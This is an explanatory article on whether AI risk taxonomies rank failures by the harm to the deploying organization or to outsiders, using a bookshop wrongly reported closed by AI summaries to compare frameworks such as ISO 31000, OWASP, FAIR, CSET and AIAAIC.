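# Organization-centred and third-party-centred harm classification in AI risk taxonomies

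## Who can be harmed and what a harm classification does

A harm classification is a set of categories for sorting the ways artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail or might fail. Companies use them to decide which risks to work on, and regulators use them to decide which failures a company has to report. Whoever writes one has to decide whose harm counts. An organization-centred classification sorts or ranks failures by the harm they do to the company that builds or runs the system, while a third-party-centred one does so by the harm to people, businesses or communities outside that company. Some schemes score both kinds of harm.

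### One failure, two records

Suppose that for several weeks a company's chatbot tells people who ask about bookshops in a small town that one of the shops has closed for good. The shop is open, and its owner has never bought anything from the company or used the chatbot. Nobody is physically hurt and no property is damaged, but some customers stay away and the shop's sales fall.

A very similar case occurred in Willoughby, Ohio, in the summer of 2026, involving Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above ordinary search results) rather than a chatbot. *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed* (Weitzenkamp, 2026) reports that a customer came into the Viridian Bookshop in mid-July and said she had skipped it weeks earlier because of the summary. The owner, Chanel Bush, spent weeks trying to get the text corrected, but the error kept returning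 after it was fixed. Sales had been dropping before anyone at the shop knew why, and a bookseller, Jay Jackson, told News 5 Cleveland about being afraid of losing the job. Neither account gives a figure for the lost sales.

What the company's risk staff record about this incident depends on whether they classify harm to the company or harm to other people. Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* divides harm seen from inside a firm into financial, reputational and legal costs. A city magazine and a local television station have run unflattering stories, but the company has lost no noticeable revenue and nobody has sued, so an entry under these headings is nearly blank. A manager who ranks entries by cost will put it near the bottom. If the staff instead record who was hurt, the entry includes a shop, its several weeks of falling sales and a worker who feared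 for a job, but leaves out the company's costs.

The company's side of the record can also grow very large for reasons that have little to do with the size of the outsider's loss. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, covers Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor that lost customers after Google's AI results falsely linked it to a legal settlement over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River's complaint cited $388,000 in terminated contracts, and the company is seeking at least $110 million in all. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that a German court ordered Google to stop spreading false AI-generated claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs, and that Google said it would appeal. These failures resemble the bookshop's, and they appear on Google's books because the victims sued. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing,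 discussed a similar case in which an AI Overview wrongly said an Ontario bakery was about to close. It argued that an injunction would cost such a business more than the harm did. That is a judgement rather than a calculation, but if it is right, the smallest victims will tend to be missing from the company's side of the record.

Records that start from the victim also have gaps. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the German case, OECD's *German Court Holds Google Liable for Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), lists the affected stakeholder as "Business" and the harm type as "Reputational". The two publishers at the centre of the case may well have lost money too, but the entry lists no economic harm. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) does mention economic loss, because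 the musician, whom a Google summary falsely called a sex offender, could point to a cancelled concert. The monitor works from news reports, so it is unlikely to include a loss that no reporter mentions.

Google's reply in the bakery case fits neither kind of record. A spokesperson told CTV News that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are high quality. That claim is about the error rate across all summaries, so it can be true even if one error seriously damages a bakery.

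### The parties

The developer builds an AI system, the deployer puts it into use, and the user operates or consults it. A third party is anyone harmed who is none of these and has no contract with them. "Outsider" means the same thing, as does "stranger" in discussions of tort law (the law of civil wrongs). In the chatbot example, the company is both developer and deployer, the people who asked about bookshops are users, and the shop and its staff are third parties. If the town's tourist board had licensed the chatbot for its own website, the board would be the deployer.

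The Willoughby case is somewhat less clear-cut than the invented one, because Bush is not purely an outsider to Google. She manages the shop's Google Business Profile, a listing service whose terms she presumably accepted, and she later became a user of Google's AI when she argued with it at length. Outsiders in real cases often have some slight connection like this to the company, and whether it amounts to a contract can matter a good deal in court.

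A harmed company is not always a third party. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists a person, a company, an organization, a location, a product and the natural environment among the entities that AI can harm. A company on that list could be the bookshop or the firm that runs the chatbot. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, records the developer, deployer and harmed party separately, so a reader can check whether the loss fell inside or outside the company that developed or deployed the system. For an incident about search results that praised *Mein Kampf*, it lists Amazon as both developer and deployer and the general public as the harmed party.

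### Forecasts and records

A risk taxonomy categorises things that could go wrong, while an incident scheme categorises things that have. This affects whose harm counts, because a forecast can leave the victim vague. Leone de Castris's table maps sources of AI risk to hazards, and the bookshop failure would presumably fall under "inaccurate outputs", which does not specify a victim. Someone recording the failure as an incident would have to account for a particular shop.

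In practice, people use categories designed for possible risks to classify incidents that have already happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, give the example of the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose domain taxonomy of seven domains and 24 subdomains is now also used to classify cases in the AI Incident Tracker. They list the mismatch between forward-looking categories and records of past incidents as an unsolved problem. They are less concerned about the number of taxonomies, because some classify why a failure happened and others what harm it did, and a repository can use several at once. Competing definitions concern them more, because a legal definition determines what a company must do.

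### Two meanings of risk

Part of the dispute comes from the word "risk", which two families of standards use differently. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general guideline known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". It covers risk "faced by organizations" and defines a consequence as an outcome "affecting objectives". By this definition, the bookshop's lost sales count as a consequence only if they affect the chatbot company's objectives. The effect can also be positive, so a single assessment can weigh the gain from an early launch against the damage from the product's mistakes.

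The definition can cover harm to others. Its notes allow objectives to have "different aspects and categories", so a company could adopt the objective of doing no damage to local businesses, and damage to the shop would then count. This depends on the company's choice, though, and another company might not adopt that objective. The definition is also used outside corporate finance. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces it in full. A committee is reviewing a draft third edition of ISO's *Risk management*, which will replace the 2018 text.

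In product safety, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, provides guidance for people who write safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The definition of harm does not mention organizations. The procedure for reducing risk begins with the likely users and "others affected by the product". The tolerable level of risk depends on "the current values of society", whereas a company using ISO 31000 sets its own criteria. The European Union's AI Act also defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and Leone de Castris notes that harm in the Act extends to people's fundamental rights.

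The two meanings differ in whose situation one looks at when measuring how large an event's consequences are. Both allow someone to weigh the size of those consequences against how likely the event is. Leone de Castris places the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, on the organizational side even though it defines risk as a measure of probability and magnitude.

Neither meaning easily covers the bookshop's loss. Under ISO 31000 the loss barely counts because it barely affects the company. Under Guide 51 it does not count because lost sales are neither an injury to health nor damage to property or the environment. A definition that takes the outsider's point of view can therefore still leave out this outsider's loss. The standards bodies seem aware of a gap between the two meanings. A catalogue entry from DPS, Albania's standards body, lists a new ISO project, number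 31011, whose scope distinguishes risks that organizations face from risks that they cause, and both from risks that society faces.

### Five ways a classification steers attention

The simplest way is to leave a harm out, as Guide 51 does with purely financial loss. A reporting form can also leave out a whole class of victims. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template for incident reports focuses narrowly on users in its question about who was affected, while the OECD's framework has reporters specify whether groups such as businesses were affected. Because the bookshop is not a user, someone could fill in the Commission's template faithfully and describe the chatbot's failure without mentioning the shop.

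A scheme can also obscure harms by combining them or splitting them apart. Leone de Castris divides the company's own losses into three categories. If a scheme kept those three and added only one for "impact on others", an outsider's lost sale, broken leg or wrongful arrest would all fall into that one category. Managers who gave each category similar time in a meeting would then spend only about a quarter of it on harm to outsiders. CSET classifies financial loss as tangible harm and reputational damage as intangible, so when a business suffers both, the harm is split between two categories and neither shows all of it.

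The same harm label can refer to different parties' losses. In Leone de Castris's list of internal costs, "reputational" means that consumers lose trust in the company with the AI system. In the OECD's entry on the German case, it means damage to the publishers' good name. Merging the two datasets on that label would count Google's reputational loss together with that of the publishers it harmed. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) criticise a related problem. They cite a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though a missing fail-safe is a condition of the system and has not yet hurt anyone. They also argue that companies prefer to talk about risks because doing so lets them deflect accountability for harms, but theirs is an opinion piece and does not measure this effect.

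Schemes that record both kinds of harm still have to combine the scores, and the rule they use can decide the result. On an impact scale (a rule that turns consequences into a score) running from 1 to 5, the bookshop failure might score 1 for harm to the company and 4 for harm to outsiders, since a few bad months could close a new shop. A leak of the company's own trade secrets might score 4 and 1. If the company averages the two scores, both failures get 2.5. If it keeps the higher score, both get 4. If it takes an average that gives its own losses three times the weight, the bookshop failure gets 1.75 and the leak 3.25. If failures scoring above 3 go to senior management, managers see neither failure under the simple average, both under the higher score, and only the leak under the weighted average.

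A reporting threshold is the kind and size of harm that obliges a company to notify an authority, so lesser harms need not be reported. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version replaced this with California's definition of a "critical safety incident". A bookshop's losses would never reach a billion dollars. Bush told Weitzenkamp that several other small businesses had contacted her about the same problem. Many small losses might add up to a large one, but a threshold that applies to each incident separately does not count the total.

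The order in which a document prints its categories is a weaker signal than any of these, because it is not always a ranking. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists death and serious harm to health before disruption of critical infrastructure. But the reporting deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure and ten days for a death, so the list does not rank harms by urgency. Guide 51, by contrast, states that its list "shall be" the order of priority: safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Without such an instruction, or deadlines or scores that follow the same sequence, readers can infer little from the printed order about what the drafters thought most important. The order may still affect what readers notice, but that is a separate question for experiments.

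### Where the positions part

A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a person. A negligence claim fails without one, however careless the company was. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. The bookshop's lost sales are an example, but the income a shop loses after a delivery robot smashes its window is not, because that loss follows from property damage.

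The most important disagreement is over whether the company ends up bearing the losses its failures cause outsiders. If courts, disclosure rules and angry customers reliably make it do so, a company that ranks failures by its own costs will also attend to outsiders' losses, and it will have figures its managers already know how to use. If those losses mostly stay with outsiders, the same ranking will miss them. Tort doctrine bears directly on this question, and it treats physical injury very differently from lost sales.

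People also disagree about whether a taxonomy's order and wording affect its users' priorities. Much of the argument over which harm to list first, or whose loss a label should describe, assumes that they do. But users may instead set priorities according to budgets and deadlines, and pay little attention to the headings.

Critics of organization-centred schemes still face the awkward question of whether third-party-centred schemes cover third parties' losses. A scheme can put people outside the company first and still have no category for a shop that lost a summer's trade.

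## The case for ranking harm by its cost to the organization

The argument for an organization-centred ranking starts from the fact that only the company can change the chatbot, not the bookshop or the people who read the chatbot's answers. A manager at the company has to decide whether an engineer spends next week fixing false statements about local shops or an outage that keeps paying customers out. That manager can look up the company's invoices, staff hours and sales, but has never seen the bookshop's accounts. The company also pays for the repair, so the manager will have to justify it to a finance director.

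The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, says in its Risk Rating Methodology that business risk "is what justifies investment in fixing security problems". Its example is a company that could spend $100,000 on controls to stop $2,000 of fraud a year. The controls would take 50 years to pay for themselves, so the company may reasonably accept the fraud, unless it also hurts the company's reputation. A manager can make this comparison only if the harm and the controls are both measured in money.

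The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, a standard from a consortium of more than 800 organizations, applies the same reasoning to the whole company. If security staff state their risks in money, directors can add them up and compare them with the risks in a loan portfolio or on a trading desk, and others can check the estimates later. The standard's example is an estimate that an earthquake has a 10% to 20% chance of damaging a data centre within the year, at a cost of between $1,000 and $5 million. The wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is, whereas a manager's promise to take harm to society seriously gives no number to check.

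Companies know less about their own losses than this argument implies. The Open Group concedes that many organizations do not measure what an incident cost them, and that others count only the easy items, such as staff hours and replacement equipment. Still, the manager has a rough idea of the company's losses and no idea of the bookshop's.

These arguments would satisfy someone who cares about the bookshop only if the company's costs were related to the bookshop's losses. Defenders say they are, because the company pays for harms to others through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

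### The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology

OWASP starts from the formula risk = likelihood × impact, but in practice a tester rates the two separately and looks up the result in a table. To rate likelihood, the tester scores eight factors from 0 to 9. Four describe the attackers (their skill, motive, opportunity and number), and four describe the weakness, such as how easily attackers could find it. Likelihood is low if the average score is below 3, medium from 3 to just under 6, and high at 6 or more.

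OWASP divides impact into technical impact (damage to data and services) and business impact (damage to the company that runs the application). It calls business impact more important and tells testers to use it instead of technical impact whenever they have good information about it. The table gives the scores for the four business impact factors, the figures from OWASP's worked example, and an illustrative scoring of the bookshop failure, which uses zero where none of OWASP's options applies.

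| Business-impact factor | Scores | OWASP's example | Bookshop failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial damage | 1 if the loss is smaller than the cost of the fix; 3 or 7 for a minor or significant dent in yearly profit; 9 for bankruptcy | 1 | 1 |
| Reputation damage | 1 if minimal; 4 if major accounts leave; 5 if goodwill suffers; 9 if the brand does | 2 | 1 |
| Non-compliance | 2 for a minor breach of the rules; 5 for a clear one; 7 for a high-profile one | 1 | 0 |
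| Privacy violation | 3 if one person's data could get out; 5 for hundreds of people; 7 for thousands; 9 for millions | 5 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.25 (low) | 0.5 (low) |

The flaw in OWASP's example has a medium likelihood (4.375) and a high technical impact (7.25), so it would rate as high severity on technical grounds. Because the business impact is low, OWASP rates the overall severity as low. The privacy score of 5 means that hundreds of people's personal information could leak. OWASP considers the low rating a correct result of the method, and it blames much of the distrust between security teams and business managers on testers who ignore the business context.

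Privacy is the only factor that the tester scores by counting people rather than the company's costs. Averaging the four factors limits how much this helps those people. A leak of millions of people's data, with the lowest listed option on the other three factors, averages 3.25 and only just reaches medium. Averaging also lowers the score for the company's own bankruptcy, which comes to 3.75 with the lowest listed options elsewhere.

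OWASP lets companies add factors, and suggests loss of human life as one for a military application. If the chatbot company added a factor for harm to outsiders and gave the bookshop failure the maximum score of 9, the average over five factors would be 2.2, which is still low. The new factor would need about 1.7 times the weight of each of the others to raise the rating to medium. OWASP also permits weighting, so a company can use the method to account for harm to outsiders, but only if it has already decided that such harm matters.

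Other security indices define impact similarly. Stanford's *Comprehensive Cybersecurity Risk Index (CCRI)* defines business impact as the effect on the client's business processes, reputation and regulatory compliance.

### How outsiders enter FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), the method behind The Open Group's standard, measures risk in money rather than as a score. The standard defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. An analyst always measures that loss from the position of the "primary stakeholder", the person or organization that owns or is accountable for the asset at risk. Loss can take six forms: lost productivity, response costs, the cost of replacing assets, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damaged reputation.

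FAIR analysts also divide losses into primary and secondary. According to the FAIR Institute's *Primary vs. Secondary Loss in FAIR™ Analysis*, primary losses come from the event itself and the company's own response to it, while secondary losses come from the reactions of outside parties. A fine is therefore a secondary loss, even though the company pays it directly.

The Open Group illustrates this with a payment processor that suffers a data breach. The processor's recovery costs are a primary loss. Criminals then use the stolen data to defraud consumers, some of whom demand relief from the processor. The standard reclassifies these consumers as "Secondary Threat Agents" because they are now attacking the processor's finances. The label is an accounting category and implies no blame, but it shows that the analysis counts victims' losses only through what they cost the processor. The analyst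 includes the cost of the consumers' lawsuit and of any credit monitoring the processor buys for them, but leaves out any fraud losses they never recovered.

The full method works with ranges and probability distributions. Reduced to averages, the calculation is:

*expected yearly loss = events per year × (primary loss + probability of a reaction × secondary loss)*

Suppose the chatbot wrongly reports 200 shops as closed each year. Each error takes $150 of staff time to correct, and one in a hundred leads to a lawsuit or press story that costs the company $60,000. The company's expected loss is 200 × ($150 + $600), or $150,000 a year. If each shop loses $10,000 in sales, the shops together lose $2 million, none of which is included in that calculation. If suing became harder and the chance of a lawsuit or press story fell to one in two hundred, the company's expected loss would drop to $90,000,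 but the shops would still lose $2 million.

The probability that outsiders will react can also follow the harm quite closely. The FAIR Institute gives the example of a stolen database of encrypted personal information. If the thieves lack the key, the company would not generally expect outsiders to react, and the people in the database have lost little. If the thieves also have the key, fines, notifications and credit monitoring become much more likely, and so does real harm to those people. Ranking the two thefts by cost to the company would also rank them correctly by harm to the people in the database.

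### From an outsider's loss to the company's priorities

The claim that harm returns to the company is really several claims, and it needs all of them:

1. A failure costs an outsider something.
2. Somebody outside the company notices the loss.
3. They trace it to the company's system.
4. Somebody who can impose a cost on the company, such as the victim, a regulator or a customer, chooses to act.
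5. The action succeeds, because the law recognises the claim or because customers have somewhere else to go.
6. The company's bill grows with the size of the outsider's loss.
7. The company's staff foresee the bill when they rank failures, and managers act on the ranking.

The Open Group states the second and third steps explicitly. It describes detection by an outside party as a yes-or-no condition that every other external reaction depends on. In its example, an employee uses legitimate access to customer records to commit identity theft. Customers, regulators and lawyers cannot hurt the company unless someone traces the theft to it.

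The Willoughby case nearly failed at the third step, because the shop learned of the error only when a customer happened to mention it. If PPC Land is right that an injunction would cost a small bakery more than the error did, the fourth step is doubtful for small losses in general.

The evidence on the sixth step is mixed. Safe Security's *Understanding “Secondary Loss”, the Price of a Data Breach* gives the example of Anthem, a health insurer that paid $115 million to settle a lawsuit over the theft of nearly 80 million records. That is a large sum for one company but less than $1.50 a record, and many of the victims were presumably Anthem's own members rather than outsiders. In contrast, the contractor Wolf River Electric is seeking more than 280 times the value of the terminated contracts in its complaint against Google, so a company could in principle pay far more than an outsider's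 most visible losses.

Ranking harms by their cost to the organization can still put outsiders' losses in the right order when the company pays only a small part of them. If the company pays a tenth of every outsider's loss, a failure that costs outsiders $1 million will cost the company $100,000 and rank above one that costs outsiders $200,000, which will cost the company $20,000. An internal fault that costs the company $150,000 will outrank both, though, because the company bears its own losses in full.

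Ranking harms by their cost to the company is less reliable when the company bears a larger share of some harms than of others. Suppose it bears half the cost of third parties' physical injuries but only a hundredth of the cost of their lost sales. Then $100,000 of injuries costs the company $50,000, while $1 million of lost sales costs it $10,000, so the harm that is ten times larger ranks lower.

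### MITRE's "External Harms"

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. Entry AML.T0048, *External Harms*, covers adversaries who use their access to a victim's system to cause harm outside it. The definition lists financial or reputational harm to the organization first, then harm to its users, then harm to the general public.

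"External" here means outside the system, so the company's financial losses count as an external harm. The entry is still broader than OWASP's four factors or a FAIR estimate, because an analyst can use it to record harm to the public that costs the company nothing. MITRE doesn't score the three groups, so the order in which it lists them is not a ranking.

The larger limitation for the bookshop is that the definition requires an adversary. The chatbot gave a wrong answer without being attacked, so the lost sales don't qualify. They would qualify if a rival bookseller had broken into the system and planted a false closure notice. This limit makes sense for a catalogue of attacks, but a company that used ATLAS as its complete list of AI harms would leave out accidents.

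### What OWASP says misinformation leads to

OWASP also publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks for applications built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. One entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, doesn't require an attacker, so it covers the bookshop failure. It lists "security breaches, reputational damage, and legal liability" as possible results of misinformation. A breach may expose customers' data as well as the company's, but reputational damage and legal liability are the company's own losses. Legal liability implies that someone else was harmed, but the entry includes that harm only as a source of legal trouble for the company.

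The examples follow the same pattern. Air Canada's chatbot gave travellers wrong information, and OWASP describes the consequences as operational disruption, legal complications and a successful lawsuit against the airline, but does not mention what the travellers lost. In an invented scenario, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without ensuring that it is accurate, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP concludes that a company can be "at risk of reputational and financial damage" even when nobody attacks it.

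In both examples the harm led to a court case, and the people harmed had been using the chatbot. OWASP does not discuss what happens if the patients never sue.

OWASP does include some harm that costs the company nothing. It says that chatbots have misled people into thinking experts were still debating unsupported medical treatments, and it mentions no lawsuit over this. But these people are users too, and several of the recommended precautions also depend on users, who are supposed to read warning labels, take training and check answers against other sources. The bookshop's owner would never see the label on somebody else's conversation, and has to hope that the customer takes it seriously.

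The wording seems to have changed in the 2026 edition, which drew on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises the new edition's account of the dangers of misinformation as security incidents, financial loss or operational disruption. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, mentions operational disruption and poor human decisions. Neither summary mentions reputation or legal liability.

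"Financial loss" could be anyone's, including a bookshop's. Infosecurity Magazine also describes misinformation as output credible enough to influence an automated workflow, an AI agent's action or a human decision, which would include a customer's decision to avoid a shop. The new wording, as the magazine reports it, could therefore cover an outsider's loss, but it does not single outsiders out.

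The main reason for the change appears to be that a model's output can set off further actions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's review, describes the 2025 entry as mostly about users who trusted fluent answers too much and the new one as dealing with this further risk. It quotes OWASP's warning that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". In Invicti's example, an AI assistant reports a software flaw that does not exist, and the company loses three hours of an engineer's time to the search for it.

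### Outsiders who cannot react

The immediate objection is that this ranking overlooks harm to outsiders who cannot react. In a FAIR estimate, a shop that never learns why its customers left adds nothing to the probability of a reaction, though it may add a little to the cost of staff time if somebody at the company happens to find the error. The same is true of a shop that knows what happened but cannot afford a lawyer.

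A company can therefore reduce its measured risk either by preventing the harm or by making a reaction less likely or less expensive. The Open Group's standard recommends both. It says that a company whose breach of customer data has become public can usually reduce its losses by admitting what happened and compensating people fully, which is good for the victims. It also says that companies need effective crisis communications because sympathetic media coverage can minimise legal and reputational damage, but such coverage does not help the people whose data leaked. The advice to admit a breach concerns those that are already public, so it gives a company no financial reason to reveal one that nobody outside has noticed.

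Defenders can reply that a security team has no way to measure society's losses. Its staff do not know how many customers avoided a shop, what they spent at other shops instead, or how much of the fall in sales would have happened anyway. The Open Group's remarks about measurement lend this some support. If companies struggle to measure their own losses, they will do worse with other people's, and the standard warns that tools can give managers false confidence by reporting more precision than the estimates support. A guess about social harm might then replace a well-founded estimate of the cost of an outage. Staff who wanted a larger budget could also choose a guess that supported their request.

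This reply is persuasive for diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read. It is weaker for the bookshop, because the company could ask the owner for sales figures, or at least count how many open shops its chatbot had reported closed. Testers using OWASP's privacy factor already count the people affected without putting a price on the harm to them. FAIR analysts are expected to estimate how reputational damage will affect a company's share price and cost of capital, which is probably no easier than estimating a small shop's lost sales. They give a range to account for the uncertainty, and could do the same for the shop.

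Defenders' better answer is that an organization-centred ranking changes with the law. If the company does not bear outsiders' losses, legislators can raise fines or make it easier to sue, and the company's existing method will reflect the change without a new taxonomy. In the example of the 200 shops, raising the chance of a costly reaction from one in a hundred to one in ten would increase the company's expected loss from $150,000 to $1.23 million a year. That would give the manager a strong financial reason to fix the chatbot, even without seeing the bookshop's accounts.

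## The case for ranking harm by what outsiders suffer

A legislator deciding whether to raise the fine for false chatbot answers needs to know what those answers cost the shops. The company's own estimate leaves that out, so lawmakers can sensibly correct an organization-centred ranking only if someone else records what outsiders lose.

Another argument for ranking harm by what outsiders suffer is that they have little choice about being exposed to it. A company that launches a chatbot expects to profit from it, and can delay the launch, insure against mistakes or withdraw the product. Users can switch to another chatbot. The bookshop's owner has no such option, because other people will go on asking the chatbot about the shop. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) defines two groups of victims with little choice. "Participants" encounter an AI system because they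 are doing something else, such as applying for a job. "The public" come to harm in parts of civic life that they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street.

Outsiders usually cannot inspect the system either. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. It cut many people's hours drastically although their health had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look at the software. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and gave wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. The vendor presumably lost little before the lawsuit, so a ranking based on its losses would have placed this harm low.

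Sometimes a company gains from the harm its AI system causes. Hoffmann cites accusations that online marketplaces, including Coupang and Amazon India, rigged their search results to favour their own products over competitors'. If so, the marketplaces gained sales that their competitors lost. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that saved money by matching shifts to predicted store traffic, which left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes. Those workers had a contract with the company, so they were not third parties, but in both cases a scheme that counts only the company's losses would miss the harm and might even treat the system as a success.

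Companies also have little reason to publish such cases. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) point out that, without legislation and reporting standards, admitting a harm mainly exposes a company to legal, financial and reputational risk. The AI Incident Database has tried to collect official responses from developers and deployers since 2023, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the reports tagged as responses were not official responses. Many recorded what victims or legislators did, or quoted a spokesperson contacted by a journalist.

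### What counts as an incident

The OECD's definition covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

1. injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
2. disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
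4. harm to property, communities or the environment.

The victim does not have to be a user or customer, and the system does not have to malfunction. The company's losses are irrelevant unless the company itself suffered one of the four harms.

The bookshop's lost sales don't clearly fit this list, though they might count as harm to property or to a community. When Abercrombie and colleagues compared their taxonomy with others, they found that the OECD's had no category for financial and business harm. The OECD's monitor is more flexible in practice, since its entry on the Canadian musician mentions economic loss.

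Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions differ most clearly on whether to count harm that has not happened. The OECD counts only actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also includes "near harm". The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository includes events that could cause harm, but only if they become public. A car that narrowly misses a pedestrian can therefore count as an incident in one collection but not in another. Statutes usually define narrower categories of serious incident.

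A count of incidents is a poor guide to the number of victims, even in a scheme designed around them, because a failure that recurs or harms many people may count as one incident. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three public databases and counted each harmful event or ongoing episode once, together with any later lawsuits. Under that rule, 200 shops wrongly reported as closed might be a single incident.

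### CSET's framework, applied to a fatal crash

CSET's AI Harm Framework requires four elements: an entity, harm or potential harm to that entity, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divides harm into tangible harm, which an observer can verify (a broken arm or lost income), and intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly (discrimination or psychological harm).

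Organizations are supposed to adapt the framework to their own data, and the table uses CSET's version for the AI Incident Database. The real case is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. Hoffmann and Frase use it as an example of a direct link, and the table's other entries apply their definitions to the facts.

| Field | Uber crash | Bookshop failure |
|---|---|---|
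| AI system | The car's recognition model | The chatbot |
| Developer and deployer | Uber | The chatbot company |
| Harmed entity | A pedestrian | A shop |
| Actual or potential harm | Actual: the pedestrian died | Actual: sales fell |
| Link to the AI's behaviour | The model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, so it recognised this one late | The chatbot said the shop had closed, so customers stayed away |
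| Tangible harm | Physical health or safety | Financial loss |
| Intangible harm | None apparent | Detrimental content (misinformation) |

The pedestrian had no contract with Uber and no say in the test, but the CSET form does not need a special category for such a person. Unlike Guide 51, the form also covers the bookshop's loss, because CSET defines financial loss as being unable to keep, have or get something of monetary value.

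The causal link between the AI and the harm is the hardest field to fill in for the bookshop. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had behaved differently. The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi fails this test, because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. A customer who says the chatbot kept her away establishes that the shop suffered some harm, but not how much of the fall in sales the chatbot caused.

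The framework also separates cases by whether harm occurred, nearly occurred or was only possible. If a self-driving car runs a red light and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the crossing is empty, it is a "harm issue". In 2016, two years before the fatal crash, an Uber in self-driving mode ran a red light and nearly hit another car. The OECD's definition would not count this as an incident, but CSET annotators can record it.

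One case can involve both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families. It stopped their payments and pushed many into debt, which was a tangible financial loss. The model also treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, so the authority disproportionately accused immigrant families, which was an intangible harm.

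CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one of their cases, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this disappointed the fans, while others might argue that it caused the fans or the referee emotional distress. Anyone who ranks harms to outsiders has to settle such questions, which a company's accountant can usually ignore.

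### The AIAAIC's harms and stakeholders

The AIAAIC taxonomy defines harm as damage to "third-parties" from the use of an AI, algorithmic or automation system. Abercrombie and colleagues call their approach "outside-in": they began with more than 1,500 publicly reported incidents and issues and built categories to fit them. An "inside-out" taxonomy would have started from a system's vulnerabilities. The result has nine types of harm:

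- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

These are divided into 69 specific harms. Annotators mark each harm as actual if the sources state it happened, or potential if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely.

They also record who was affected. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) lists nine stakeholder groups in the AIAAIC data: artists and content creators, businesses, the general public, government, investors, subjects, users, vulnerable groups and workers. The bookshop would be classed as a business that suffered financial and perhaps reputational harm. "Third parties" is a loose term here, since users, workers and investors often have a contract with the company. The financial category also covers legal and operational harm to a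 business, so an annotator could conceivably use it for the deployer's own losses.

The specific harms overlap on purpose. A large enough incident, for example, can cause both physical harm, which includes damage to one person's health, and societal harm, which includes damage to public health. Annotators therefore don't have to force a complicated case into one category, but nobody can find the total harm by adding up the categories. A manager who ranked incidents by the number of categories assigned would also rank those with the most thorough annotators higher.

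### Comparing a death with a lost summer's trade

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also rates severity. As of December 2026 it has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". Ten of them come from CSET's taxonomy, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and assigns the levels. According to MIT, its ratings agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other.

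"Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a trivial financial loss and a loss that no journalist asked about can receive the same rating. The bookshop's loss may be rated too low for this reason, since neither news report on the Willoughby case gives a figure for lost sales. The scale also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many incidents.

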